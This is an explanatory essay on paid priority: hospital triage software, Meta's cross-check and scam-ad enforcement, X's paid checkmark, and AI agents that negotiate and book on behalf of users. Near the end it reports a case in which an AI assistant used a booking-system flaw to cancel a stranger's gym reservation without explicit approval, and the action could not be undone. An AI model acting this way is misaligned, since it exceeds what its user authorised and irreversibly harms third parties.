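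After the departments adopted the tool, the share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292. The departments handled 9.6% more visits with no extra staff or space, and revenue rose by $15.4 million. The researchers estimate that a hospital with more patients than it can handle could pay up to $66 a visit for a tool that made it 5% faster and still break even. The lead author works for Danaher, a medical technology company. The study compares periods before and after the change, so other changes may explain part of the gain. It didn't examine whether rich and poor patients benefited equally.

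A tool like this can help everyone by shortening the queue. But a hospital that judges software by the profit it brings in has a reason to prefer privately insured patients for the extra places, because private insurers usually pay more than public ones. Leaving insurance out of the score, as this tool does, is an important protection. The European Union's AI Act classifies emergency triage systems as high-risk, which gives buyers there another reason to ask what goes into the score.

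Patients' messages to doctors also form a queue. Their number rose 157% during the pandemic and has stayed high, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* explains that the backlog is worst at clinics that serve poorer patients, which have few staff free to sort messages and are therefore interested in AI that flags emergencies. AI triage at these clinics could mainly benefit people who pay little. But a health system with both concierge and ordinary patients could just as easily use AI to put concierge members' messages first. None of these studies describes a system that does so, but many health systems use proprietary software whose inputs patients can't see.

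Insurance does appear in appointment software. *Prediction without intervention*, a 2026 review of models that predict who will miss an appointment, finds insurance type "again and again" among the predictors. Clinics can use such predictions to book two people into one slot. If each has a 40% chance of missing the appointment, both will turn up 36% of the time, and one will have to wait. Someone whose insurance leads the model to predict that she will attend gets a slot to herself.

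The Regulatory Review's *Patient Versus Algorithm* (2023) describes an earlier tool from the software company Epic that used past missed appointments to predict future ones and apparently led clinics to double-book low-income patients. The resulting long waits could make patients more likely to miss their next appointment. Clinics can instead use such predictions to help patients attend. In the trials that *Prediction without intervention* cites, phoning the patients whom a model had picked out cut missed appointments by roughly 40%.

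### How a score can favour payers without seeing payment

Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes and heart disease. One sees specialists whenever she needs to, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other works hourly shifts and skips appointments she can't afford, and her care costs $5,000. Software that accurately predicts next year's spending will rank the first woman higher. If a hospital uses that ranking to decide who gets a nurse's regular help, it will choose the woman who already gets more care.

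In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found racial bias in software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software used future cost as a stand-in for illness. Its inputs left out race but included insurance type and detailed past costs, according to NEJM Journal Watch. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers compared patients by race rather than ability to pay, so the figures don't show how much rich patients gained over poor ones. But using cost this way would understate illness in any group that gets less care than it needs.

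The researchers then worked with the software's maker on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84% in tests. The tests don't show which version hospitals went on to use. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* later proposed the standard that patients with the same score should have the same basic needs. Fixing such problems needn't be expensive, since *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling* found that a clinic could eliminate a racial gap in waiting times without significantly raising scheduling costs.

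Language models can pick up preferences that nobody chose. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) showed an OpenAI chat model pairs of invented patients and asked which patient should get scarce help, such as a quicker specialist appointment. They told it that both patients had identical needs and would benefit equally. The model favoured non-donors over major donors to the hospital, and a donor had a 32% chance of being chosen in an otherwise even match. It also disfavoured friends of the hospital's leaders. It chose the patient listed first 76.6% of the time.

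Hospitals have often made the opposite mistake and favoured donors. But a model that marks people down for donating still lets money affect who gets care, and an operator could reverse the preference with a line of instructions. Other models have been inconsistent. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found that changing a patient's income or insurance status sometimes shifted Chinese models' diagnoses by more than ten percentage points.

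A paired test can expose this kind of bias, but it would have missed most of the bias in the 2019 software. Two records that differ only in the patient's ability to pay would show the same past spending, so they would get nearly the same score. To find a proxy, an auditor has to check whether real patients with equal scores are equally ill, which requires the hospital's own records.

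## Moderation that treats valuable accounts differently

Social networks also have to triage, on a much larger scale than hospitals. In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was trying to enforce its rules on about 100 million pieces of content a day. Even at 99% accuracy, it would have made a million mistakes a day, according to *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* (2022) by the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation.

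Software makes most moderation decisions because no company could hire enough people to read every flagged post. Human reviewers' attention is therefore scarce, and without it some people lose posts that broke no rule. For example, Meta's software once removed a post about breast cancer symptoms as nudity, although the rules allowed it.

Treating valuable accounts differently leaves other people exposed to danger. In 2025 an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers posted two pictures of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. According to the Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case But Calls Out Systemic Human Rights Concerns* (2026), Meta did not review either threat promptly. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, which led to a closer review, and Meta eventually disabled the account. She hadn't paid for attention, but someone without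 friends at the company might have waited much longer.

### How cross-check works

Meta has given some accounts extra human review since 2013, under a system it calls cross-check. In October 2021 its lists held about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* (2024).

When Meta decides that an ordinary user's post breaks the rules, it usually removes the post or covers it with a warning. In 2022, a flagged post from a listed account went through these steps instead:

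1. Software or a reviewer found that the post broke a rule. Meta left it up.
2. A regional team that knew the local language looked at it. If the team found no violation, the process ended.
3. If the team did find one, the post still stayed up while a second group, the Early Response Team, checked it. This group could remove the post, or excuse it as newsworthy.
4. In hard cases, the Early Response Team consulted policy, legal and communications staff.
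5. In rare cases, Meta's senior leaders decided.

Reviewers at any step could decide to keep the post up, but only those at the third step or later could remove it. Decisions took more than five days on average, but about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Syria and Afghanistan. One post waited 222 days. Meta told the board that posts get most of their views soon after they go up, so a listed account's rule-breaking post could reach most of its audience before anyone took it down.

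The footballer Neymar, for example, posted a video containing intimate images of another person without that person's consent. It stayed up for more than a day and got 56 million views. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. It removed the images but did not apply the normal penalty of disabling his account. The Oversight Board noted that Meta later signed a deal with him to stream games on Facebook, though it didn't say the deal was connected to how Meta handled the post.

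### Whether listed accounts paid for their place

For businesses, media organisations and creators, one criterion for a place in cross-check was how much money the account spent or brought in across Meta's apps. In its description of the system, Meta says it lists "advertisers of high value", among others, partly to protect revenue. Nobody could buy a place directly, and many listed accounts belonged to politicians, journalists or human rights defenders, who had paid Meta nothing.

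Cross-check was paid priority for advertisers that qualified by their spending. It was an unusual kind, because Meta doesn't tell accounts that they are on the list, so an advertiser could benefit for years without knowing it.

Meta's commercial interests also affected which countries benefited. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but 20% of the listed accounts and 42% of the posts that went through this review. Meta's average revenue per person there was about three times that in Europe and 12 times that in Asia-Pacific.

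### What the list cost other users

The delay harmed people who saw or appeared in harmful posts. Other users also got less of reviewers' time. In 2021 Meta began adding a second part to cross-check, in which software selects posts from any account that may have been flagged by mistake. The same regional teams handled both parts and had to review the listed accounts first.

If reviewers didn't reach an ordinary user's post within two to four days, Meta took it down without further review. When reviewers did check such posts, they found that 70 to 80% broke no rule. Many of the posts they never reached probably broke no rule either.

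Suppose a regional team moved 100 reviews from listed accounts to ordinary ones. At those rates, it would save 70 to 80 innocent posts from ordinary accounts. Meta gave the board figures showing that 30% to 90% of listed accounts' flagged posts were innocent, depending on the period, so removing 100 of them without a review would wrongly take down 30 to 90. Putting listed accounts first may therefore have prevented more mistakes in some periods. But Meta put them first all the time, and it gave the board no sign that it checked whether cross-check's final decisions were correct.

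### Meta's reason and what it has changed

Meta says it uses cross-check to prevent mistaken removals. It gives the example of journalists in war zones, whose reports on armed groups software can mistake for support. It also argues that a mistake matters more when an account has millions of followers. That is a fair objection to counting every post equally, because losing a mayor's flood warning is worse than losing a holiday photo. But a harmful post from a large account also reaches more people, so audience size is as much a reason to decide quickly as to decide carefully.

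How Meta chose accounts did not match its explanation well. A dedicated team made sure that eligible government officials were on the list, but Meta had no comparable system for finding journalists and human rights defenders who needed protection. The board concluded that cross-check served business concerns more directly than human rights. The board accepted that Meta might protect some accounts for commercial reasons, but wanted posts from those accounts to go through a separate process so that business partners would not compete with other users for reviewers.

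Meta has since fixed some of the worst problems. By mid-2023 it had cleared the backlog for listed accounts, according to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*. For 90% of cases created in the first half of that year, the time to resolve a case fell by 96% compared with the previous six months, a cut that would turn five days into about five hours. Meta also cut by 55% a separate list of accounts that were completely exempt from certain rules.

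In its reply to the board's recommendations, Meta agreed to separate commercial listings from public-interest ones "wherever possible". It said it already removed some extremely harmful posts before finishing the extra review. But it refused to mark listed accounts publicly or let users apply to be listed, because it feared that hackers and manipulators would exploit these changes.

Those dangers are real for a dissident, but they are weaker reasons for hiding that a large advertiser is on the list. The board had suggested marking business partners but not human rights defenders. Meta also declined to publish how many views rule-breaking posts get while awaiting review. A total would not identify anyone, and without it outsiders can't measure the harm the delay still causes.

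More recent changes could help ordinary users. *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025) reports that Meta consulted the board in March 2025 about extending cross-check to more people. Meta then invested more in a system that sends the same post to several reviewers and follows the majority. In 2026 it began using more advanced AI to enforce its rules, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If the AI makes fewer mistakes, fewer people will need a human to correct one. But whoever controls the remaining human reviews will still have to decide whose posts to review first.

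### Scam advertisers and their strikes

The link between money and leniency is more direct in advertising. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about scam ads. Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Its staff estimated that users saw 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud.

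Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the documents gave a "selective view" of the company's approach. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a newer figure. He also said that users' reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. On the points most relevant to paid priority, the story gives these details and replies:

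| What the documents described | Meta's reply |
| --- | --- |
| Meta banned advertisers only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud | No specific reply |
| Likely scammers below that threshold paid more for ads | The aim was to make them less competitive. In tests, scam reports fell and ad revenue fell slightly |
| A small advertiser needed at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay | No specific reply |
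| In the first half of 2025, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of Meta's revenue, about $135 million | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |

The gap between eight flags and 500 strikes is weaker evidence of favouritism than it looks. A large advertiser runs more ads, so it would collect more strikes even if it broke the rules no more often. For example, 500 bad ads out of a million is a lower rate than eight out of twenty. The two numbers also come from different documents and may not count the same offences.

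Size doesn't explain every case. In 2024 Meta found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules against deceptive practices. Meta charged the company more and kept it as a customer, though it told Reuters that it later cut ties.

Meta has also given some advertisers a version of cross-check. It sells most of its ads in China through 11 large agencies. When its software flags an ad from one of them, the ad stays up until a person reviews it, which can take days or may never happen. According to one internal document, the delay gave scammers enough time "to accomplish their objectives".

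In May 2025 Meta's staff examined 800 Chinese ad accounts that had run $28 million worth of rule-breaking ads in a month. More than three quarters of the spending came from accounts with this protection. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies behind the accounts, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". Meta told Reuters that the figures weren't final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

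Smaller agencies then resold access to the protected accounts. One of Meta's official partners advertised an "80% lower chance of suspension", and Horwitz found that he could set up an account for $30 or less. He openly told the sellers that he wanted to run banned ads, then used the accounts to run ads promising returns of 10% a week, which more than 20,000 people saw. Meta says it forbids its Chinese agencies from working with foreign resellers, and it put its partner programme under review. This is the closest thing in the public record to an open market in lenient moderation, and it harms the people who see the scams.

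### Charging suspects more

An advertiser with 500 strikes gets gentler treatment because it spends a lot, which is favouritism. Charging suspected scammers a higher "penalty bid" is different because it treats them worse for looking dishonest.

Suppose an honest shop offers $10 to show an ad, and a suspected scammer must offer 50% more, or $15, to beat it. A scammer willing to pay only $12 loses, and users don't see the scam ad. A scammer willing to pay $20 wins, and Meta collects more than it would have from the shop. So the penalty removes some scams but leaves those that make the most money from their victims.

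It also gives Meta a financial reason to remain unsure whether advertisers are frauds, and none of the extra money goes to their victims. If its software gives each of 100 advertisers a 90% chance of being a fraud, and those estimates are accurate, Meta lets about 90 frauds continue in order to spare about 10 honest businesses. Meta could instead pause the ads until the advertisers proved who they were, but it would lose the income in the meantime.

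In Meta's tests, scam reports fell and revenue fell slightly, which is some evidence that the penalties were not just a way to profit from fraud. But another internal document shows that Meta was under little pressure to go further. The company was earning $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that carried a higher legal risk, almost certainly more than any settlement with regulators would cost. According to the document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was company policy.

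The documents also include targets for reducing the share of Meta's revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. Meta's managers worried that a sudden drop in scam revenue would upset its business projections, which is a reason to leave up ads that the company already knows how to find. The difficulty of detecting such ads could also explain the gradual targets.

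### X's checkmark

Platforms also sell better treatment openly. Twitter's blue checkmark used to mean that the company had confirmed an account was authentic and notable. Now that Twitter is X, people can get the checkmark by buying a Premium subscription.

The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms. One of the three breaches was the design of X's checkmark. Article 25 of the act bans interfaces that deceive users, and the Commission found that the checkmark suggested X had verified people when they had only paid. The other two breaches concerned X's public database of advertisements and researchers' access to data.

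The Commission did not fine X for selling reach or for ranking subscribers' posts higher. X could in principle resolve the Commission's objection to the badge, and still charge for it, by checking subscribers' identities properly or giving the badge a more accurate name.

However, reach was part of the product. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, examined the code X has published for its "For You" timeline. In the March 2023 version, the software multiplied a subscriber's ranking score by 4 for people who followed the subscriber and by 2 for people who didn't. A subscriber's post could therefore appear above one rated almost four times as highly. Each boosted post pushed someone else's further down, and people read only so many posts in a sitting. The boosts were cost shifting, unless the people who had not paid would have ranked just as low without them.

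### What the published code leaves out

By the September 2025 version, those boosts had disappeared or were in code that no longer ran. Bekavac and Mayer found this by tracing each decision back from the finished timeline through some 615,000 lines of code and checking that the live system could reach every part they examined. X had left old code in place, so an auditor who only searched for the checkmark could have reported a boost that X had already abandoned.

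The checkmark still enters the ranking indirectly. X's code passes each author's subscription status to a model that predicts how people will respond to a post, for example by liking it or replying. The release doesn't include the model, and it sets all 30 weights for combining such predictions to zero because X stores the real values elsewhere. The release therefore doesn't show whether the status raises a post's score, lowers it or makes hardly any difference.

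The release still includes an older service that puts subscribers' posts first by default, and the code for phone notifications uses it. X has also advertised more prominent replies as a benefit of its paid plans. But Bekavac and Mayer warn that published code doesn't show which parts X has switched on. They did not study the rewritten system that X published in January 2026.

They found 13 places where the running code depended on something that X had left out. Several involve Grok, X's own language model, which can label posts as spam or low quality. The code shows the labels but not how Grok assigns them. X has reasons to hide some of these details, since spammers would use them to avoid detection. But as X hands more decisions to Grok, outsiders will learn less from published code about who gets favoured.

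Someone with access to the model could settle the main question by scoring matched posts with the subscription status switched on and off. The DSA lets approved researchers request data that platforms don't publish, and Bekavac and Mayer list the data they would need. They also cite the European consumer organisation BEUC, which argues that posts boosted by a subscription may need a label, as advertisements do. No regulator has yet decided whether they need one.

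### Paying for protection and support

Meta also sells a badge through Meta Verified, a monthly subscription it launched in 2023 that includes an identity check, monitoring for impostors and access to support staff. The identity check makes the badge more informative than X's, but the other two benefits raise the same problems as safety features sold as optional extras.

In a similar fraud in October 2024, an impostor hacked the Facebook account of a Royal Canadian Air Force recruiter and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam. She reported it to Meta several times, and dozens of her friends also reported it. Meta took about a month or longer to act. By then, one former colleague had lost C$40,000, and at least four others in the military had also lost money. Meta declined to comment.

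Her experience was common. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users were sending about 100,000 valid reports a week about scammers who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. The staff hoped to reduce that to 75%. A year earlier, Meta had told staff to concentrate on scammers who posed as celebrities and major brands, partly because this impersonation upset advertisers and public figures.

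Perez (2026), in *Meta’s Oversight Board says account bans lack due process, transparency*, reports that the board found little customer support for people appealing the loss of their accounts. When free help is this poor, access to a person is worth paying for, so Meta, like other sellers of priority, gains if free help stays poor.

No public evidence shows that Meta neglects free users' reports in order to sell subscriptions, and the neglect in 2023 probably had more to do with layoffs and other priorities. Whether subscribers take help away from everyone else depends on whether their fees pay for extra staff. Monitoring for impostors depends less on staff because software can do much of it, and extending it to everyone would protect their contacts too.

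### Priority for expertise

The DSA also creates a kind of priority that nobody can buy. Under Article 22, national regulators can name an organisation a "trusted flagger" if it has expertise in finding illegal content, is independent of the platforms and reports accurately. Platforms must deal with its reports first when they fall within its field. Trusted flaggers publish yearly summaries of their reports, and a regulator can withdraw the status from one that repeatedly submits inaccurate reports.

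Other people's reports may wait longer as a result, just as they would behind a paying customer's. The justification is that reviewers can do more good in the same hours. Suppose 90 of every 100 reports from a child-protection group are correct, but only 30 of every 100 from the general public. A reviewer who starts with the group's reports will find three times as much illegal content, whereas ranking reports by an advertiser's budget wouldn't help the reviewer find more.

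Platforms still need to sort reports by the harm they could prevent, because an expert group's accurate report about counterfeit handbags shouldn't go ahead of a death threat reported by the victim. Trusted flagger status also favours organisations that can afford to hire experts. Meta runs a similar programme, Trusted Partners, with more than 400 organisations representing 113 countries. Meta chooses the members of its programme, whereas a regulator chooses trusted flaggers under the DSA.

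People without an organisation behind them can challenge a platform's decision through an independent dispute body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). More than 12,000 were within its remit, and it had decided over 10,000 of them by the end of that month. But it could see the disputed content in fewer than 3,000 of those decisions, and has asked platforms to send it the rest.

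## Agents that bargain and queue for the people who pay for them

Someone who can't get a platform's attention can now have an AI agent write the appeal and follow up on it. The same agent could haggle over a used car or book a campsite the moment reservations open. Its user may gain without making anyone else worse off, but when people compete for the same money or place, giving one person a better agent can leave someone else with less.

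### Sharing a gain and making it bigger

Suppose the owner of a desk would sell it for anything above $60, and a buyer would pay up to $100. Any price in between makes both of them better off, and together they gain $40, which economists call the surplus. At $80 they gain $20 each. If the buyer gets a better agent and pays only $70, she gains $10 more and the seller gains $10 less.

An agent can also create a surplus. If the buyer would never have found the desk without her agent, the whole $40 is new surplus, and some of it goes to the seller. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect large gains of this kind, because agents make it much easier to search, compare offers and negotiate.

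### What Project Deal measured

Anthropic's Project Deal, which ran in December 2025 and was published in April 2026, found signs of both effects. Claude interviewed each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and traded without consulting anyone. In the one market whose deals people carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

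Two of the four markets used a random mix of the stronger model, Opus 4.5, and the weaker Haiku 4.5. Opus earned sellers $2.68 more for the same item and saved buyers $2.45, in both cases at the expense of the person on the other side of the deal. Each amount was about a fifth of the median price of $12.

Each Opus user closed about two extra deals, which may have benefited both sides. But most items were one of a kind, so an Opus agent that bought a snowboard may have left another buyer without one.

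Participants couldn't make up for a weaker model by telling it to bargain aggressively. Sellers who gave that instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. Buyers who gave it didn't pay less.

People with the weaker model mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. After the trading, participants saw their results from all four markets and ranked them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance could easily produce that gap, but with so few people, the survey shows only that the disadvantage wasn't obvious.

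The participants were volunteers from one AI company who traded cheap second-hand goods with colleagues, using money the company had given them. They had little reason to bargain ruthlessly, and strangers negotiating over a car or a salary might get quite different results. Anthropic also warns that the price differences may overstate the effect of the better model if part of Opus's advantage came from finding good opportunities.

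When Anthropic asked, 46% of participants said they would pay for an agent like this. There is no public evidence that any company supplies agents to both sides of a real market and charges for the stronger ones, but there seems to be demand for such a service.

### When both sides pay for a better agent

Suppose two people with weak agents would agree on a price of $12, and a better agent costs $1 a deal. If the effects in Project Deal simply add together, the results are:

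| Who has the better agent | Price | Seller keeps, after any fee | Buyer pays, with any fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | $12.00 | $12.00 | $12.00 |
| Seller only | $14.68 | $13.68 | $14.68 |
| Buyer only | $9.55 | $9.55 | $10.55 |
| Both | $12.23 | $11.23 | $13.23 |

Upgrading leaves the seller $1.68 better off and the buyer $1.45 better off, whether or not the other upgrades. So both upgrade, the price moves by only 23 cents, and both end up worse off than if neither had upgraded. The company that supplies the agents collects $2. It could charge the buyer and seller almost $2.45 each before the buyer would give up the upgrade, for a total of nearly $4.90 on the sale of a $12 item. People were likewise worse off in the queue where everyone bought priority and waited as long as before.

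The example leaves out any extra deals that better agents find, which might be worth more than the fees. It also adds the two effects together, as Anthropic's statistical model did, but an experiment with other models suggests that they may not combine this way.

### Whether the seller's agent matters more

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models, from the old GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3, haggled with one another as both buyers and sellers of real cars, homes and electronic devices. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, or $520 on a $20,000 car. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points, or $2,980. GPT-3.5 was the weakest bargainer, so the gap between these figures may differ when both models are strong.

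If the seller's agent usually matters more than the buyer's, companies will tend to benefit more than consumers, because the company is the seller in most purchases. The seller's agent may have mattered more in this experiment because only it had access to what the product had cost, so it could work out how far it could safely lower the price.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, reversed that advantage. In their experiment, a buyer ordering stock from a supplier knew whether demand was high or low, and the supplier didn't. The two agents negotiated how much to order and what to pay. The study covered 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In one part, Liang and Xu paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini in both roles and compared the results with pairs of identical models. The buyer's share of the surplus was:

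| | Seller uses GPT-5-mini | Seller uses GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer uses GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| Buyer uses GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | 37.9% |

A stronger agent helped its own side in every case. But when both sides upgraded from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2, the buyer's share fell from 41.9% to 37.9%. The buyer still had a reason to upgrade, because keeping GPT-5-mini against a GPT-5.2 seller would have left it with 35.2%. Comparing only the pairs with identical agents hides this benefit, because the seller's agent improves at the same time.

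The effects of the two upgrades are not additive. Starting from two weak agents, upgrading only the buyer's agent raises the buyer's share of the surplus by 10.4 points, and upgrading only the seller's lowers it by 6.7. Those effects sum to a gain of 3.7 points, but when both sides upgrade, the buyer's share falls by 4. The total surplus would have had to grow by more than a tenth to make up for that smaller share, and it grew by much less.

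On average, the seller's upgrade moved the split by about 10.6 points and the buyer's by about 6.6. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern, but this time the buyer had the private information, so private information cannot be the whole explanation. Liang and Xu found that GPT-5.2 held out longer than GPT-5-mini as a seller, which earned it an average profit of $931 instead of $680. In Project Deal the two effects were almost equal, perhaps because both sides were ordinary people with similar goods and knowledge.

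### Why a stronger model can still bargain badly

Capability predicted the winner when both models came from OpenAI, but not when they came from different companies. Liang and Xu compared the best models from Alibaba, OpenAI and Google, which are all highly capable and reached agreement every time. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% of the surplus when it sold to the other two, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 47.9% as a seller and got 66.7% as a buyer.

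*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents built on Qwen and DeepSeek models could work out what the other side cared about but often didn't use that knowledge to get better terms. When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the buyer gained, because the seller made concessions without getting anything of equal value in return.

Bargaining hard can also cost a seller money. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, o3 was the best overall at holding out for a good price, but it completed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1 bargained a little less hard and made the largest total profit, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5.

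Instructions can matter more than the choice of model. Liang and Xu told each agent how quickly delay would reduce a deal's value to each side. In the OpenAI pairs, buyers got about 67% of the surplus when they were the patient side and about 26% when the seller was. That 41-point gap is more than twice the 17-point gap between the best and worst combinations of models. It costs nothing to tell an agent to be patient, so a user with a cheap model might make up some of the difference. But the other agent in this experiment also received the patience figures as facts, whereas a real opponent might not believe them.

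More money can even be a disadvantage. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers' agents with large budgets gave in sooner and got smaller discounts on the same products. A rich user who tells her agent she can afford the full price may pay more than a poorer user with an identical agent.

### Availability, quality and quantity

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, describe three ways people's access to agents can differ. Availability is whether a person can use an agent at all, which depends on price, language, digital skills and whether anyone offers one where they live. Quality covers the agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, access to other systems and disposition, such as how hard it bargains. Quantity is how many agents a person can run at once.

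Of four tenants looking for a flat, one might have no agent and another a free one that checks the listings each morning. A third might pay for an agent that replies to new listings within seconds, and a fourth might run 50 agents that contact every landlord in the city. Sharp and colleagues note that several limited agents can sometimes do better than one good one, although extra agents add little if they all take the same approach. Quantity most distinguishes agents from earlier technology, because running many agents is more like having a large staff than a better tool.

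Agents could also narrow the gap between rich people and everyone else. Rich people already have lawyers, accountants and assistants. A cheap agent could give other people some of the same help by filling in forms, finding benefits they are entitled to and warning them about misleading prices. The cost of running models has been falling, and a basic agent may soon be good enough for many tasks.

This argument is strongest when people aren't competing with each other. A mother claiming child benefit needs an agent that fills in the form correctly, and she loses nothing if her neighbour has a better agent. In a negotiation, her result depends on how her agent compares with the other side's. If basic agents improve but expensive ones improve just as fast, she may get the same price as before.

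Still, poor people negotiate mostly with companies rather than with rich people, and companies already have the better bargainers. Liang and Xu report that Walmart uses AI agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. A small supplier facing such a system might gain more from getting any competent agent than from replacing a good agent with an excellent one. These experiments can't show whether that is true, because everyone in them bargained through an agent.

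Sharp and colleagues also warn that people with few other sources of help will rely on their agents most, so they will suffer most when the agents fail or the provider changes the terms.

### Agents that hunt for places

Many campsites, swimming lessons and restaurant tables go to whoever books first. *The AI in the line* (Isaacs, 2026) reports that Canada's *Globe and Mail* found it remarkably easy to get a sought-after booking with an AI bot. Keiwan Wind, who teaches information systems at McMaster University, told Isaacs that nobody has good evidence on how common the practice is. Getting a booking bot used to require a programmer, but now a user can often do it by describing the task to an AI.

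Suppose 1,000 people try to book 100 campsites by hand when they become available at 8 a.m., and each has a 10% chance of getting one. If 100 people get agents that book instantly, they take every site and the other 900 get nothing. If everyone then gets an agent, each person's chance returns to 10%, but they have all paid for agents. Shahidi and colleagues describe a similar problem in hiring, where many companies receive several times as many applications as before because applying now takes little effort. Each applicant gains by sending more applications, but together they overload the hiring process.

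Booking agents can also do some good. If someone cancels a dental appointment at midnight, an agent that is checking for openings can fill a slot that would otherwise have gone unused. An agent can book for a nurse who is on a ward at 8 a.m., or for someone whose disability makes a website hard to use.

Restaurants are already struggling with such agents. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reports that British restaurants have had difficulty managing automated requests, as Meta launches its personal agent, Muse, in the UK. In *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, Barmann (2026) asks whether "a regular person with human fingers" can still get a table at a popular San Francisco restaurant. Jackson (2026) notes in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?* that in 2024 New York regulated bots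 that book sought-after tables.

In the clearest known case of harm to another customer, a man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a class at an Australian gym. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent found that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it used this flaw to remove a stranger from the list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government security agency, noted that the man hadn't explicitly approved this and that the agent couldn't undo it.

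This wasn't paid priority because the gym wasn't selling it, and ordinary use of a booking agent isn't paid priority either. The campsite treats every request alike and serves the earliest, so a person who pays for a fast agent is in much the same position as the candidate who pays for a tutor. That changes if the booking service charges for better access. Resy, an American restaurant-booking company, has launched reservations in ChatGPT, and *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Resy has banned bots. An approved assistant could therefore book tables that other agents can't. If Resy charged an AI company or its subscribers for that approval, it would be selling priority.

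### Why detecting bots doesn't settle what is fair

Wind expects that trying to block every bot on a booking site would start an arms race, in which agents learn to vary their timing and spread their requests over many accounts so that they look like separate people. Wind writes that even a perfect detector "does not answer the ethical question". A bot that helps one parent book one swimming lesson is very different from one that collects 200 places for a reseller. To tell them apart, the site has to know whom the agent is acting for and how many places that person is taking.

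Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that if a person is entitled to use a website, they should normally be able to send an agent instead. An agent acting within its user's limits is a tool similar to a browser, and a site shouldn't turn people away because of the browser they use. In return, agents should identify themselves and show that a real user has authorised them. Sites could still restrict agents to prevent specific harms such as fraud or overloaded servers, using the mildest measure that works. Some sites told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single request can create 20 times as much traffic as a human user.

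Comparing an agent to a browser works well when the agent is reading a newspaper, but less well when a place goes to the first request, because the user with the faster tool gets it. Pattison and colleagues do say that an agent should respect limits that would also bind its user. A site could apply that idea by accepting agents but letting them act no faster than a person typing.

Banning all agents wouldn't make booking fair either. As Wind points out, first come, first served already favours people with fast internet, flexible working hours and the time to sit at a screen when bookings open. A cleaner who starts work at 7 a.m. has little chance of getting a campsite when bookings open at 8 a.m., even if no bots are competing for it.

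### A free agent for everyone

Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that everyone should be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, even if other people can buy better ones. The most urgent job of such an agent would be to protect people from bad deals. In the experiment by Liang and Xu, the cheapest group of models accepted a deal that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the best models. Nearly all the failures came from two older models that don't reason through a problem before they answer.

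That kind of protection needn't be expensive. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check that a deal is profitable before an agent can accept it. For a household, a payment app could refuse any purchase above a limit the user has set. This would also address the overspending in the study by Zhu and colleagues, where agents sometimes went over their budgets.

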